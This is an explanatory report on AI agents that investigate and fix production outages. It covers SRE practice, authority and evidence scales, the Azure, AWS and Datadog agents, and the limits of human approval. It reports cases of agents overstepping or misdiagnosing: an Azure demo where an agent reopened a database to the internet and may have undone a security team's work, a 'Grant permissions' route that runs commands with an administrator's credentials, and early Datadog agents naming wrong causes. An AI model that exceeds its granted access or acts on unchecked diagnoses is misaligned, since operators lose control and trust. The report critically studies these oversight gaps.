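# AI agents that diagnose and fix production incidents, and how far their root-cause explanations can be trusted

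## How an incident is handled and where an AI agent comes in

Companies that run online services have begun to use AI agents to help handle outages. When a shop's checkout page starts timing out, an agent reads the telemetry, the records a running system emits: metrics (numbers sampled over time), logs (lines of text that programs write), traces (the path of a single request from service to service) and events such as deployments. It chooses each query based on the previous result. It then writes a root-cause explanation, an account of what failed, how the failure spread and which evidence shows it. Some agents stop there, some propose a fix, and a few carry the fix out. All of these are operations agents, meaning language-model systems that choose their own queries, and sometimes their own actions, while handling an incident.

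Knowing how people handle outages makes it easier to judge when an agent's root-cause explanation is good enough to act on. The discipline, called site reliability engineering (SRE), began at Google more than two decades ago, according to Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues in *AI in SRE*, an account of the company's own agents.

### Objectives, alerts and the engineer on call

A team has to define what a service should do before it can say that the service is failing. Google's *Service Level Objectives* starts with an indicator, which is a measured quantity such as the time a request takes or the share of requests that fail. A service level objective (SLO) sets a target for the indicator, for example that 99% of a certain kind of call will complete in under 100 milliseconds. No team can sensibly promise 100%, so the objective comes with an error budget, the rate at which the service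 may miss it. An incident is then a period in which a service fails, or is credibly about to fail, to meet its objective.

A service that must be available 99.99% of the time has a budget of about 13 minutes of downtime per quarter, according to Google's *Being On-Call*, so an on-call engineer must be reachable at all hours. Monitoring software sends an alert to the engineer's phone, ideally because of a symptom that threatens the objective. The engineer typically has 5 minutes to respond for a user-facing service and 30 for a less urgent one. Handling an incident takes about six hours on average, including finding the cause, fixing the bugs and writing a postmortem (a review of what happened). These figures come from the first edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, which has since been completely rewritten for a second edition, so they give the order of magnitude but may not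 reflect current policy.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey by Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), divides incident handling into six stages. Detection establishes that behaviour is abnormal and when it became so. Triage groups the related alerts into one incident, rates its severity and finds the team that owns it. Localization ranks the likely locations of the cause, such as a service, a machine or a recent change. Diagnosis explains the mechanism, with evidence. Mitigation restores service. Learning turns the verified outcome into lasting improvements, such as a new test, a new monitor or a corrected runbook (a written procedure for a known type of problem).

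Mitigation often comes before diagnosis, and should, despite the order of the list. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* warns engineers in a major outage against their first instinct to hunt for the root cause. They should first divert traffic, drop load or switch off a subsystem, while saving the logs for later. O'Reilly's *Incident Response* defines resolving an incident as reducing its impact or restoring the service to its previous condition, and an engineer can do either without knowing why the service broke.

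### The payment service and its cache

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a company that deploys a new release of its payment service. The release keeps objects in a cache, a store of recently used data in memory, but the cache has no size limit, so memory fills up. The language runtime spends more and more time on garbage collection, which finds and frees unused memory, and payment calls stall while it runs. The checkout service gets no answer and sends its calls again. These retries add traffic to the already slow payment service, latency climbs, and the company misses its objective.

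The fault is the unbounded cache, a condition that could produce wrong behaviour and was present from the moment of release. The slow checkouts that triggered the alert are a symptom, and the abandoned orders are the impact. The survey defines the root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated causal chain that an operator could have acted on, which here is the release's configuration. The root cause need not be the first event or the component whose metrics look worst. It also depends on how far someone investigates. Looking further might reveal that nobody load-tested the release, or that checkout retries too aggressively, and the survey allows for several conditions jointly producing one incident.

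If the engineer restarts the payment processes, memory empties and latency drops. This mitigates the incident for a while, but the cache fills again because the same release is still running. A rollback, which returns the service to its previous version, removes the fault.

Neither recovery proves that the cache was to blame. A restart would also have closed leaked network connections or cleared a stuck process, so latency would have fallen under those faults as well. The rollback is better evidence, but only that something in the release was at fault. Releases usually carry many changes, and if the cause was a new database driver shipped alongside the cache, rolling back would have fixed that too. Rolling back also restarts every process, so the restart alone could explain the first few minutes of good health. Ruling that out requires the service to stay healthy for longer than the cache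 took to fill. To confirm that the cache was the cause, someone would have to run the same release again on a test system, with a size limit on the cache and nothing else changed.

According to Google's troubleshooting chapter, engineers can often find only probable causes for a failure in production. Several factors may have to coincide, the system may have to be in a particular state before it fails, and engineers don't want to cause another outage to find the cause.

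The same chapter describes a real case that resembles the payment example. A customer of App Engine, Google's platform for hosting applications, saw latency rise almost tenfold while processor use nearly quadrupled. A developer noticed that a certain database call had increased along with the latency, which suggested a missing index. The correlation was real, but the explanation was wrong, because investigators then saw that images, which never touched that database, had also slowed down. With the customer's public launch due the following week, Google's engineers recommended a more powerful type of machine, which brought latency down to an acceptable level before anyone knew the cause. It later emerged that a security scanner had triggered an old bug in the application's access control, creating thousands of access-list objects that the application then checked on every request.

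### What the agent does, step by step

Software has long helped with this work. The simplest kind is a fixed script, such as one that restarts a process when its memory use passes 90%. On the payment service, that script would restart the process repeatedly and leave the bad release in place. Statistical tools, known as AIOps, came next. The first generation turned telemetry into anomaly scores, and the second added maps of service dependencies so that a program could trace symptoms back towards a source. Both follow the same steps for every incident, and both are known to be weak in cases like this one, where retries can make the affected service (checkout) look more abnormal than the faulty one (payment). An operations agent, by contrast, chooses each observation based on the previous one. Zhao and colleagues still prefer the specialized models for scoring large streams of data. They report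 that, in production comparisons, much of the agents' advantage was attributed to gathering more evidence rather than to reasoning better over the same evidence.

In the payment incident, an agent's investigation might start with an alert that checkout is slow. Its first query fetches traces of slow checkouts, which show that the time is spent waiting for payment. A surge of customers may have overloaded the payment service, its database may have slowed down, or the new release may have broken something. The traffic graph shows the payment service receiving far more calls than usual, which is consistent with either a surge of customers or retries.

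The useful next query is one for which the hypotheses predict different results. The agent could count customer sessions separately from calls, or compare memory and garbage-collection time between machines on the new version and machines on the old one. Comparing machines is an excellent test if the rollout is only half complete, because both groups handle the same traffic and use the same database but run different releases. If every machine already has the new version, the agent can only compare measurements from before and after the rollout, and plenty of other things may have changed in the meantime.

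Suppose memory use rises in the new version but not in the old one, and the agent reads the code change and finds a cache without a limit. A good explanation separates what the agent observed from what it inferred. The agent observed that memory has risen on these machines, between these times, since the release. It is natural to infer that the cache is filling the memory, but this remains an inference until someone looks at a memory snapshot. According to the survey, agents should mark this difference, state their uncertainty, and propose the probe that would separate the remaining candidate causes.

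The next step is to propose rolling the payment service back to its previous version. Before anyone executes the rollback, something has to check that the old version is still deployable and that nothing else now depends on the new one. The outcome also needs checking afterwards, because a message that the rollback command succeeded shows only that the command ran. According to the survey, recovery is complete when the service meets its objective again and the queues that built up downstream have returned to an acceptable state.

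Zhao and colleagues write one turn of this loop as a formula:

dₜ ~ π(Bₜ, O₀:ₜ, Gₜ, Kₜ, T, P), and if dₜ is an action aₜ, then aₜ must lie in Aₜ, the set of allowed actions.

Here dₜ is the decision at time t, which may be a query, a test, an action, a call for human help or a stop. The policy π uses the agent's current view of the candidate causes (B), its observations so far (O), the dependency map (G), stored operational knowledge (K), the available tools (T) and the rules and permissions (P). The safety condition, in the second half of the line, is that more evidence can make the agent surer of its diagnosis but never expands what it may do without asking.

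Google runs a loop much like this one in production. Its AI Operator receives an alert, runs several investigations in parallel, tests hypotheses and selects a mitigation. It then waits for a set period. If the alert has cleared, the loop ends; if not, the agent investigates again, using the failed attempt as new evidence. When it cannot find a cause, or the case falls outside its limits, it passes the incident to a human along with its investigation history. Checking whether the alert has cleared tests only the symptom, so restarting the payment service could end the loop without fixing the underlying cause.

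### How much the agent may do

An agent's ability to diagnose a failure is separate from its permission to change a running system. The survey grades that permission by authority level, the strongest action an agent may take without a new human decision. The most important distinction is between reading telemetry and having write access, which allows the agent to change the running system.

| Level | What the system may do | What people still do | Instance |
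|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Score or rank the data it receives | Interpret the result and act | DeepLog, which flags unusual sequences of log entries |
| L1, copilot | Retrieve, summarize, explain, recommend | Select the evidence and carry out every action | RCACopilot, where a fixed routine collects diagnostics and a language model then names a cause |
| L2, read-only investigator | Choose and run its own queries | Approve the conclusions and all changes | RCAgent, part of a workflow at Alibaba Cloud |
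| L3, supervised operator | Prepare a limited change, and execute it after a person approves | Authorize the change | Google's AI Operator, for critical operations |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Investigate and execute reversible actions from a pre-approved set | Set the policy and review exceptions | Nissist, which executes the steps of troubleshooting guides that its tools support |

Sophistication alone does not move a system up the table. In mABC, one of the surveyed systems, several agents discuss an incident and vote on the cause, but the system stays at L1 because the agents neither seek new evidence nor act on the service.

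Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, fourteen were at L1, six at L2, none at L3 and two at L4. The second system at L4 is STRATUS, which repairs test systems and undoes its own changes when they fail. The gap at L3 seems to be in the published evaluations more than in practice, because Google already has an agent that asks a human before acting. On Google's own scale, human-approved action is level 2 and unapproved action in well-defined cases is level 3. In the terms of the table, Google's AI Operator works at L3 for critical operations and at L4 for minor incidents.

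A system's level can also change from one action to the next. Google routes every change through a separate control program, Actus. If an action the agent could normally take alone looks risky at the moment, for example because production is in an unusual state, Actus holds it and requests human approval. Engineers can also stop all agent actions at once with an emergency control.

### How strong the evidence is

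The survey's second scale, the evidence grade, records how strongly anyone has tested a claim about a system.

- E0 is a concept without a test. The survey proposes an architecture of its own for operations agents, and by its own rule that would belong here.
- E1 is a benchmark, including tests by fault injection, where researchers break a system deliberately and so know the true cause. STRATUS has this grade.
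- E2 is a replay of real past incidents. Ahmed and colleagues tested a model on more than 40,000 incidents at Microsoft, giving it only their titles and summaries. The incidents are realistic, but the researchers work with hindsight.
- E3 is a deployment or a user study. Nissist had one with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. This grade shows that people use a system, and leaves open whether services recover any better for it.
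- E4 is a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and harm.

Narya, which predates language-model agents, has the only E4 result in the survey. It predicts failures and takes preventive action on virtual machines, choosing from a small fixed set of actions, and its developers measured the outcome over fifteen months. This narrow scope made the measurement possible. Neither of the two language-model systems at L4 has comparable evidence, and the survey finds that evidence generally gets thinner as systems are given more authority.

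A grade applies only to the component that was tested, not to the whole product. For instance, RCACopilot's data collector has run in production, but that is not evidence for the diagnoses its language model writes from the data.

Google ran an A/B test comparing incidents with and without a machine-written hypothesis about the cause. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the hypothesis cut the mean time to mitigation by 10%. Controlled comparisons in production are rare, but this one falls short of E4 because the researchers give neither the number of incidents nor any measure of harm, such as time lost to wrong hypotheses. The test also concerned advice to engineers, so it provides no direct evidence about agents that act alone.

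### Reviewing the action and reviewing the explanation

A human reviewer may be checking an agent's proposed action or its explanation of the cause. To check an action, the reviewer asks which service the change touches, whether the remaining machines can carry the load, and whether someone can undo it. Checking an explanation means asking whether the telemetry supports the stated cause and rules out the others.

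An engineer can approve a fix without checking the agent's explanation of the fault. The request to roll back the payment service, for example, names the service and the version, a dry run simulates the change to show what would happen, and the previous version ran well last week. Any competent engineer would approve it within a minute or so, and would be right to, whether the fault lies in the cache or in the database driver that shipped in the same release. Checking the explanation would mean repeating the queries, looking for evidence the agent never fetched and perhaps taking the memory snapshot, while customers abandon their orders and the quarter's 13 minutes of allowed downtime run out.

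Google also separates checks on an action from review of the reasoning behind it. Before an action, Actus automatically requires a dry run, looks for other changes under way and assesses the current risk. A step called justification verification confirms that the action targets an open incident, but doesn't check the reasoning. These checks are designed to limit the damage a bad action can do, and an action based on a mistaken diagnosis could pass all of them. Engineers can review the reasoning themselves, if they have time, by reading it on a screen and commenting on each step.

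An action is also easier to mark right or wrong than the reasoning behind it. In nightly tests of its agents, Google counts a mitigation as correct only when it exactly matches the human-verified answer, including the program and version. The reasoning can't be checked by exact match, so Google has a second language model grade it.

In the survey's levels, the human at L2 approves the agent's conclusions and all changes, but the description of L3 mentions only authorizing the change. A company that moves from L2 to L3 may therefore think it has kept its human check, even though the human now checks the action and not the diagnosis. That check may also weaken with habit. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect reviewers of machine-written code to tire and begin rubber-stamping as the volume grows, and the same probably happens to people who approve incident fixes at night. Reviewers are also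 prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss what it did not flag.

How much the missing review matters depends on the action. Rolling back a recent change needs little support from the diagnosis if the rollback is quick and easy to reverse. But Google also describes services that receive dozens of changes in quick succession, where returning to the last good version may remove bug fixes and security patches made since. An engineer who rolls back such a service accepts that risk because of the claim that this release is at fault.

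The explanation stays in use after the incident is over. If it wrongly blames the cache, the developers will limit the cache, ship the release again with the faulty driver still inside, and have a second outage. The explanation also goes into the incident history, which agents search for similar cases. Zhao and colleagues warn that a wrong diagnosis stored there can later be used to support another. The successful rollback makes this more likely, because the record will show an explanation, an approval and a recovery, with no note that the explanation was never checked.

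## What commercial agents may do and what their vendors report

Google built its own operations agent, but other companies can buy one. Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent, Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells AWS DevOps Agent, and the monitoring company Datadog sells Bits AI SRE. All three can start investigating when an alert fires, without waiting for an engineer to ask. Microsoft's agent can then run the fix itself, while AWS's agent writes a plan for someone else to carry out. Datadog's agent reports its findings and can pass a code fault to a second agent, which proposes a correction. The vendors' documentation is good evidence of what the products are allowed to do, but much weaker evidence that their diagnoses are right.

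### When Azure SRE Agent has to ask

Azure SRE Agent's permissions determine which resources it can access on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and its run mode determines whether it needs approval before changing them. In Review mode, the agent proposes an operation and waits for someone to press Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode, it runs the operation and reports afterwards.

Microsoft described these two modes in June 2026. In July 2025 it listed three, including a read-only one, and required a person's approval for any action on a user's behalf. In May 2026 it still recommended the read-only mode for agents that only monitor. Customers can get much the same result as the read-only mode through permissions, because a new agent has only the Reader role and can't change anything until someone grants it more access.

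A new agent starts in Review mode, but this is only a fallback. Customers choose a mode for each incident response plan (the instructions for handling a type of alert) and each scheduled task, and both default to Autonomous. On the same page, Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, so a customer who writes a production plan without changing the default goes against that recommendation. An agent with only the Reader role lacks write permission and must ask for temporary access even in Autonomous mode, but giving it a broader role removes this protection.

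Even in Review mode, the system enforces approval only for Azure infrastructure operations, according to Microsoft's *Run Modes*. The agent can send an email, post to Teams or query an outside data source without prompting for approval. Customers who want a check on these actions have to set up hooks (checks that run before or after a tool call) or tool access policies.

Emails and queries are mostly harmless, but customers can also connect their own tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software. A Microsoft employee who posts as vyomnagrani (2025) promoted this in *Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent* as a way to extend the agent to any custom tool. According to the June documentation, a custom tool that restarts a server outside Azure would not trigger the standard prompt unless the customer had written a rule for it. This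 gap matters more now that the agent also investigates systems on AWS and Google Cloud, where Microsoft offers tool approval policies as an additional control.

Only users with the SRE Agent Administrator role may approve an operation. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the approval button reads "Approve action" when the agent already has the permissions it needs. If Azure has refused the command, the button reads "Grant permissions" instead, and pressing it reruns the command with the administrator's own credentials. This lets the agent use permissions that the customer had not given it. The command still fails if the administrator also lacks the necessary role.

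Microsoft says the agent can run anything an engineer can run in `az`, Azure's command-line tool. Its examples include restarting an application, resizing a virtual machine and creating a role assignment, which gives a person or program new permissions. The agent refuses all delete and remove commands and all commands for Key Vault, where customers store passwords and encryption keys. It also respects locks that administrators place on resources. These limits prevent some of the worst accidents, but many commands that delete nothing can still cause an outage.

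Microsoft illustrates Review mode with an alert at 3:47 a.m. Memory on a production service has climbed to 94% over two hours. The agent finds no recent deployment but finds that a restart resolved a similar problem on 15 January, so it proposes another. Someone approves, memory falls to 42%, and the agent reports the incident as resolved. The evidence supports a restart well enough, but the approver has hardly any diagnosis to review, because nothing in the evidence explains why memory fills up. The January incident suggests that something keeps filling it, and, as with the payment service, the recovery can't confirm a cause.

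A demonstration that Microsoft published in 2026 is more worrying. A web application failed its health check because its database server no longer accepted connections from the public internet. After a person clicked to approve, the agent re-enabled public access and added a firewall rule, and the application recovered. An approver can't tell from the command alone whether this was the right fix, because that depends on why public access was off. If a security team had disabled it on purpose, the application needed a private connection, and the agent undid the team's work.

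### AWS DevOps Agent hands over a plan

AWS launched a preview of DevOps Agent on 2 December 2025 (AWS, 2025) and made it generally available on 31 March 2026 (AWS, 2026). Both notices introduce it as an agent that "resolves" incidents. The March notice also says it "guides teams to rapid resolution", which seems more accurate.

According to the user guide from AWS (2026), the agent maps a customer's resources and starts an investigation as soon as an alert or support ticket arrives. It compares telemetry with code and recent deployments, then writes a mitigation plan with specific actions, a way to check that they worked, and steps for reverting them. The agent can also send its findings to Slack or ServiceNow and open a case with AWS's support staff. For lasting improvements, the product page that AWS had online in November 2026 offers specifications to hand to "your coding agent or a colleague".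 On the authority scale, this is an L2 system, which investigates freely and leaves changes in production to others.

In an example from July 2026, AWS staged three faults in its network firewall product: a list that blocked a needed domain, a rule with the wrong priority, and traffic that left through one zone and returned through another. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes how an investigation runs. An alarm triggers a small program, which signs the alarm data and sends it to the agent. The agent reads the firewall and traffic logs, routing tables, firewall rules and the record of recent changes. It then matches the disruption to the change that introduced it and presents a plan for review.

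Staged firewall faults are good cases for a machine-generated explanation because a reviewer can check it quickly. The rule is in the configuration, with a record of the change, and the log shows the blocked traffic. A memory leak or a race between two processes leaves no such line to look up. Success on staged firewall faults is therefore weak evidence that an agent can explain harder cases.

The agent may also lack the evidence it needs. AWS acknowledges that its agent has a "visibility boundary" when data lies outside the built-in integrations. Customers can extend the boundary by connecting their own tools, but someone first has to notice that something is missing. If the real cause lies outside the boundary, the agent can't find evidence of it, so a plausible but wrong cause inside the boundary may go unchallenged.

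AWS has since widened the agent's role, mostly in investigation. In June 2026 it gave the agent a memory of recurring root causes, which is useful if the stored causes are correct. In November it let customers connect a whole company division at once instead of one account at a time, and added replay and automatic reviews. The agent also checks new code before release, and a preview feature runs tests in environments resembling production.

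At its re:Invent conference in December 2026, AWS introduced AWS Ops Agent as the successor product. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* reports that the agent can review changes and "help investigate and resolve issues". It is unclear from that wording whether the agent may change a production system by itself.

### How Bits AI SRE tests a hypothesis

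Datadog gives the most detailed public account of how its agent, Bits AI SRE, reasons. When an alert fires, the agent reads the alert message, any linked runbooks and past investigations of the same alert, then runs some exploratory queries. According to Tai, in *Introducing Bits AI SRE, your AI on-call teammate*, it generates several hypotheses about the cause from this information. It queries the telemetry for evidence on each hypothesis, which it then marks as validated, invalidated or inconclusive. The agent assigns these labels itself, so "validated" means that it found supporting evidence, not that a person confirmed the cause.

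If the evidence supports a hypothesis, the agent divides it into narrower ones and tests those in turn. Otherwise, it abandons that branch. Shan and Ratchford explain in *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team* that this design responds to two mistakes earlier versions made.

In the first incident, a program was falling behind in reading messages from Kafka, a system that passes messages between services. The cause was a spike in commit latency, the time Kafka took to record how far the program had read. An early version of the agent made 12 tool calls. One found the spike, and another returned critical errors from an upstream service. The agent put all the results into a single prompt for a language model to summarize. The spike was lost among more alarming results, and the model named the wrong cause.

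The newer version looks only at telemetry relevant to one hypothesis and checks whether that hypothesis could explain this particular alert. That should reduce distraction, but it also makes the investigation depend more on the initial list of hypotheses, since the agent is less likely to find evidence for a cause that isn't on the list. The exploratory queries at the start offer some protection against this.

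The second mistake was stopping too early. A group of programs on a cluster kept crashing and restarting, and the early version reported that one of them had run out of memory. Shan and Ratchford call this answer "superficially correct". The newer version traced the memory use to unusually large messages, then found deeper causes in inefficient parsing code and corrupt source maps (files that link compiled code back to the original). It also considered a memory leak and too many simultaneous tasks, but selected neither.

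The depth of an explanation matters because each level calls for a different fix. An engineer who knows only that memory ran out would restart the program or give it more memory. One who knows about the large messages could limit their size, and one who knows about the parsing code could repair it. The agent in Microsoft's 3:47 example reached only the first level.

To evaluate the agent, Datadog asked hundreds of its own teams to collect real incidents and label their causes. It feeds the archived telemetry to the agent, and a second language model scores the agent's conclusion against the label on several criteria. Datadog aligns these scores with human judgements before converting them to a pass or a fail. This replay of past incidents rates E2 on the evidence scale and is a more serious test than customer stories.

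The benchmark has limits. Engineers can only label incidents whose cause they believe they know, which probably leaves out many of the hardest, and some labels may be wrong. The agent can't request data that nobody recorded at the time, such as a fresh memory snapshot. Datadog's own systems probably also have better telemetry than most customers' do. The company uses the benchmark to improve the agent, so the score could rise partly because developers have tuned the agent to these incidents. Shan and Ratchford report that performance has improved over the past year but give no accuracy figure, so outsiders can't judge how often the agent is still wrong.

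### Approval, records and undoing a change

| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent | Bits AI SRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default authority | Reads only, until a customer grants write access; then L3 in Review mode and L4 in Autonomous mode | Investigates and writes a plan (L2) | Investigates and reports (L2); code fixes were in private preview at general release |
| Approval | An administrator approves Azure operations in Review mode; nobody does in Autonomous mode | People decide whether to carry out the plan | Engineers review and merge code changes |
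| Record | Identity, exact operation, time, trigger and result | A journal of the agent's work, plus AWS's log of account activity | Each hypothesis with its status, and links to the evidence |
| Rollback | A check after the action, but no described undo feature | Steps for reverting, written into the plan | No separate undo feature described |

The Azure record thoroughly documents what the agent did, including the diagnosis that triggered the action and whether the action succeeded. But the fields that Microsoft lists don't include one for whether anyone checked the diagnosis. Datadog's record is better suited to reviewing an explanation because it shows which hypotheses the agent rejected and why.

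The agents' safeguards are weakest for rollback. AWS's plans include steps for reverting changes, but someone has to check that they would work. Azure's ban on deletion makes some actions easier to reverse, but the agent can still overwrite a setting, which can be restored only if someone has kept the old value. Datadog's code fixes arrive as pull requests, so engineers can inspect the proposed changes before merging them. Version control keeps the previous code, but restoring it doesn't undo anything the new code did to stored data.

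### What the accuracy and time figures measure

The most striking claims for AWS DevOps Agent are 94% root-cause accuracy and up to 75% shorter resolution time during the preview. InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* quotes both figures from Sebastian Korfmann, co-creator of Agentic Hamburg. The quotation doesn't identify the incidents, the baseline or who judged the answers.

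Without these details, 94% could mean very different things. If an agent named a cause in 50 of 100 incidents and was right in 47, it would score 94% on the incidents where it named a cause, but 47% on all incidents. The standard for a correct answer can also vary. A judge might require the exact mechanism, accept the name of the faulty service, or count every answer that no customer disputed. Under the last rule, an explanation that wrongly blamed the payment service's cache would count as correct if no customer disputed it.

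AWS has described the time saving in several ways. Help Net Security's *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps* (2026) quotes Swami Sivasubramanian, an AWS vice president, promising "3–5x faster incident resolution". A 75% reduction in resolution time makes resolution four times as fast, which is within that range, but the two figures may be the same claim restated. At the preview launch, The Hans India's *AWS Unveils DevOps Agent* reported AWS's claim that the agent could find the source of a complex disruption in 15 minutes, compared with several hours for senior engineers.

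The AWS product page describes cases from two customers. One of them, Western Governors University, reports resolving a disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours, a 77% improvement. The agent traced the fault to the configuration of a Lambda function (a small program that AWS runs on demand), and a university director said its metrics matched what the team had seen. This is one incident, and nobody can know how long it would have taken to resolve without the agent. The relevant knowledge was in internal documents that the team hadn't found, so a decent search tool might have saved much of that time.

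The restaurant software company Zenchef reports an investigation of 20 to 30 minutes that would have taken one to two hours by hand, "roughly a 75% reduction". Those ranges imply a reduction of between 50% (30 minutes instead of one hour) and 83% (20 minutes instead of two hours). The 75% figure covers only the investigation, and someone still had to correct the code. If an incident took 90 minutes to diagnose and 60 to fix, cutting the diagnosis by 75% would shorten the total time by 45%.

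AWS reports that a custom skill, a set of instructions written for the agent, cut the resolution time of database incidents by 73%. The skill encodes an expert's method for diagnosing one kind of database. Some of the reduction may therefore be due to that method, and a written runbook with the same decision tree could have achieved part of it.

Datadog makes a larger but less informative claim. Shan and Ratchford write that Bits AI SRE reduces time to resolution "by up to 95%", but they give no baseline or number of incidents. "Up to" describes the best result, so a single incident could produce that figure even if the agent usually saves no time.

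Microsoft reports the volume of work its agents do. In November 2025, vyomnagrani put the total time saved across Microsoft's product teams at over 20,000 engineering hours. When the product became generally available, Microsoft claimed more than 20,000 hours saved every month, along with 1,300 agents and 35,000 mitigated incidents. That is about 15 hours a month for each agent, which is plausible. But the hours saved depend on an estimate of how long people would have taken, and the number of mitigated incidents measures how often service was restored, not how many diagnoses were correct.

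None of these figures comes from an experiment that randomly assigned similar incidents to teams with and without the agent. The closest is Google's A/B test, which found a 10% cut in time to mitigation. The products and measures differ, so Google's 10% doesn't show that AWS's 75% is wrong. But it suggests treating the larger figures as the experience of selected customers until someone publishes the average.

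Outside testing is scarce. Sandro and Tobi, who write a newsletter on AWS, tried DevOps Agent and found it good at investigating but no replacement for someone who understands the system. They advise readers not to follow its recommendations blindly, and cite one of their tests as a warning. InfoQ notes that developers on Reddit objected to the lack of an accountability model, one of them with a recent production outage in mind.

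### The vendors' case for graduated autonomy

Microsoft argues that engineers spend too much time carrying out fixes they already understand. In its example, the investigation takes five minutes, and then an engineer spends ten more finding the right page, confirming the resource and waiting for the operation. A script could do this faster but would do the same thing every time, while an agent might restart a service in one case and add capacity in another. Microsoft therefore proposes "graduated trust", in which operators give the agent more freedom as they gain confidence in it.

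Microsoft advises customers to use Review mode for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous only the triggers whose proposals they consistently approve. It recommends Autonomous for test environments, daily health checks and cost reports, and Review for production incidents and security alerts. This is sensible because it gives the agent more freedom where a mistake, such as a wrong diagnosis in a test environment, would do little harm.

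The trial period is less convincing as evidence that the agent is reliable. If cases are independent, an agent whose restarts go badly almost 14% of the time would still complete 20 restarts without a failure one time in twenty. Serious incidents are rare, so a four-week trial may include none. A record of consistent approvals shows that the agent is good only if the approvers were checking its proposals, since engineers who press Approve out of habit would produce the same record.

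Switching to Autonomous also changes what a person reviews. Microsoft describes the agents that act alone as "pre-approved", meaning someone has approved a type of action for a type of alert before there is a diagnosis to check. This is fine for a restart that is harmless even if the diagnosis is wrong. But some changes, such as opening a database to the internet, are right under one diagnosis and damaging under another, and advance approval removes a person's last chance to ask why the change is needed.

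AWS chief executive Matt Garman argued in December 2026 that even tiny error rates become intolerable when an agent repeats a loop many times. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports his example of a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 loops, which he said leaves about a 35% chance of success. The calculation, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, gives about 37%, and it assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the result.

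Neither assumption fits an incident investigation very well. A later query can expose an earlier mistake. But once an agent has settled on a wrong hypothesis, it may choose its next queries based on that hypothesis, so one error can lead to several more. Investigations are also shorter than Garman's example, and one with 12 steps at the same error rate would fail only about 1% of the time. A customer would need to know the error rate of a single diagnostic step, which AWS hasn't published.

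Garman's answer is AWS Greenlight, a service that checks each of an agent's tool calls against rules the customer has approved and blocks any call that breaks them. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) explains that the service denies access to tools by default and uses mathematical logic to find conflicts between rules. It enforces the rules outside the agent, so the agent can't switch it off. The service was in preview in December 2026, and Datadog is among the companies that are building it into their products or plan to.

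This could improve on an approval button, because software applies the same checks to the thousandth call as to the first. For instance, a rule might forbid restarting more than a tenth of the payment servers at once, and Greenlight could enforce it at any hour. But the rule would not test whether the payment service was at fault, so an agent could restart a few healthy servers because of a mistaken diagnosis without breaking it.

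Customers may also want someone other than the vendor to test such controls. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026), Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout argued that organizations still need their own ways to check whether security controls work when one provider supplies the controls, the infrastructure and the agent's runtime.

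## Why a convincing explanation may not justify an action

An engineer who acts on an agent's explanation is relying on a prediction of how the system will respond to her change, and the telemetry doesn't contain that response. The explanation can cite real graphs and name a plausible cause but still be a poor guide to what the change will do. It may also misreport how the agent reached its answer, and an engineer who has stopped diagnosing incidents herself is poorly prepared to notice either problem. Whether she should still check before acting depends on how much harm a wrong action would do and how good she is at catching one.

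### Observing a system and changing it

Telemetry records which events happened together. A fix is an intervention that changes part of the system, and its result depends on what causes what. *OOM-RL II* (2026), a paper on diagnosing software that AI agents build and keep changing, notes that a record of which code ran does not establish the code's effect. To infer that effect, an investigator needs assumptions beyond the observed association.

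In a constructed variant of the payment incident, payment calls are slow, every worker process on the payment servers is busy, calls are queuing, and checkout keeps retrying. A sale may have brought in more customers than the servers can handle. Or the database behind the payment service may be running too many queries at once, so each query takes longer and the workers spend their time waiting. Either cause would produce all of these symptoms. The engineer should add servers if they are the bottleneck. But if the database is the bottleneck, new servers would open more connections to it and slow it further, so she should instead remove servers or limit their queries.

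An agent could write an equally fluent explanation of either cause from those graphs. Counting customers wouldn't show which cause is right, because a sale can overload the database too. Processor use on the payment servers probably would show it, since it should be high if the workers are computing and low if they are waiting. If nobody recorded it, the agent could take one server out of service and see whether calls get faster or slower. But that test is itself an intervention, and it would hurt customers if the servers were the bottleneck.

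Past incidents can mislead an agent here. Suppose a company has had 100 slowdowns like this one, 80 caused by too few servers and 20 by the database. Its engineers diagnosed them all correctly and added servers only in the 80, which ended 76 of them. An agent searching the history finds that adding servers worked 95% of the time. If it then adds servers in every slowdown, it will succeed in about 76% of cases and make most of the others worse. In the notation of causal inference:

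P(recovery | servers added) = 76/80 = 0.95

P(recovery | do(add servers)) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.76

The "do" means that someone takes the action regardless of what caused the incident. The two numbers differ because the engineers used their diagnoses to decide when to add servers, and the history may not record those diagnoses.

Some statistical methods get closer to causes from observed data alone. One, RCD, treats the failure as an intervention on the faulty component. *Efficient Fault Localization in a Cloud Stack Using End-to-End Application Service Topology* (2025) explains that RCD adds a variable that is 0 in normal operation and 1 during the anomaly, then searches for the metrics that this variable affects directly. The search should exclude checkout's slowness because payment's slowness accounts for it. However, RCD splits the data at random, so two runs on the same incident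 can return different causes.

Timing is another weak clue to the cause of a fault that better statistics can improve. *Praxium* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing faults after software installations, notes that the last installation before an anomaly may not be the faulty one, especially when a team ships several close together. The system uses a method called CausalImpact to find the installation that best matches the change in telemetry, and it picked the right one in all nine trials.

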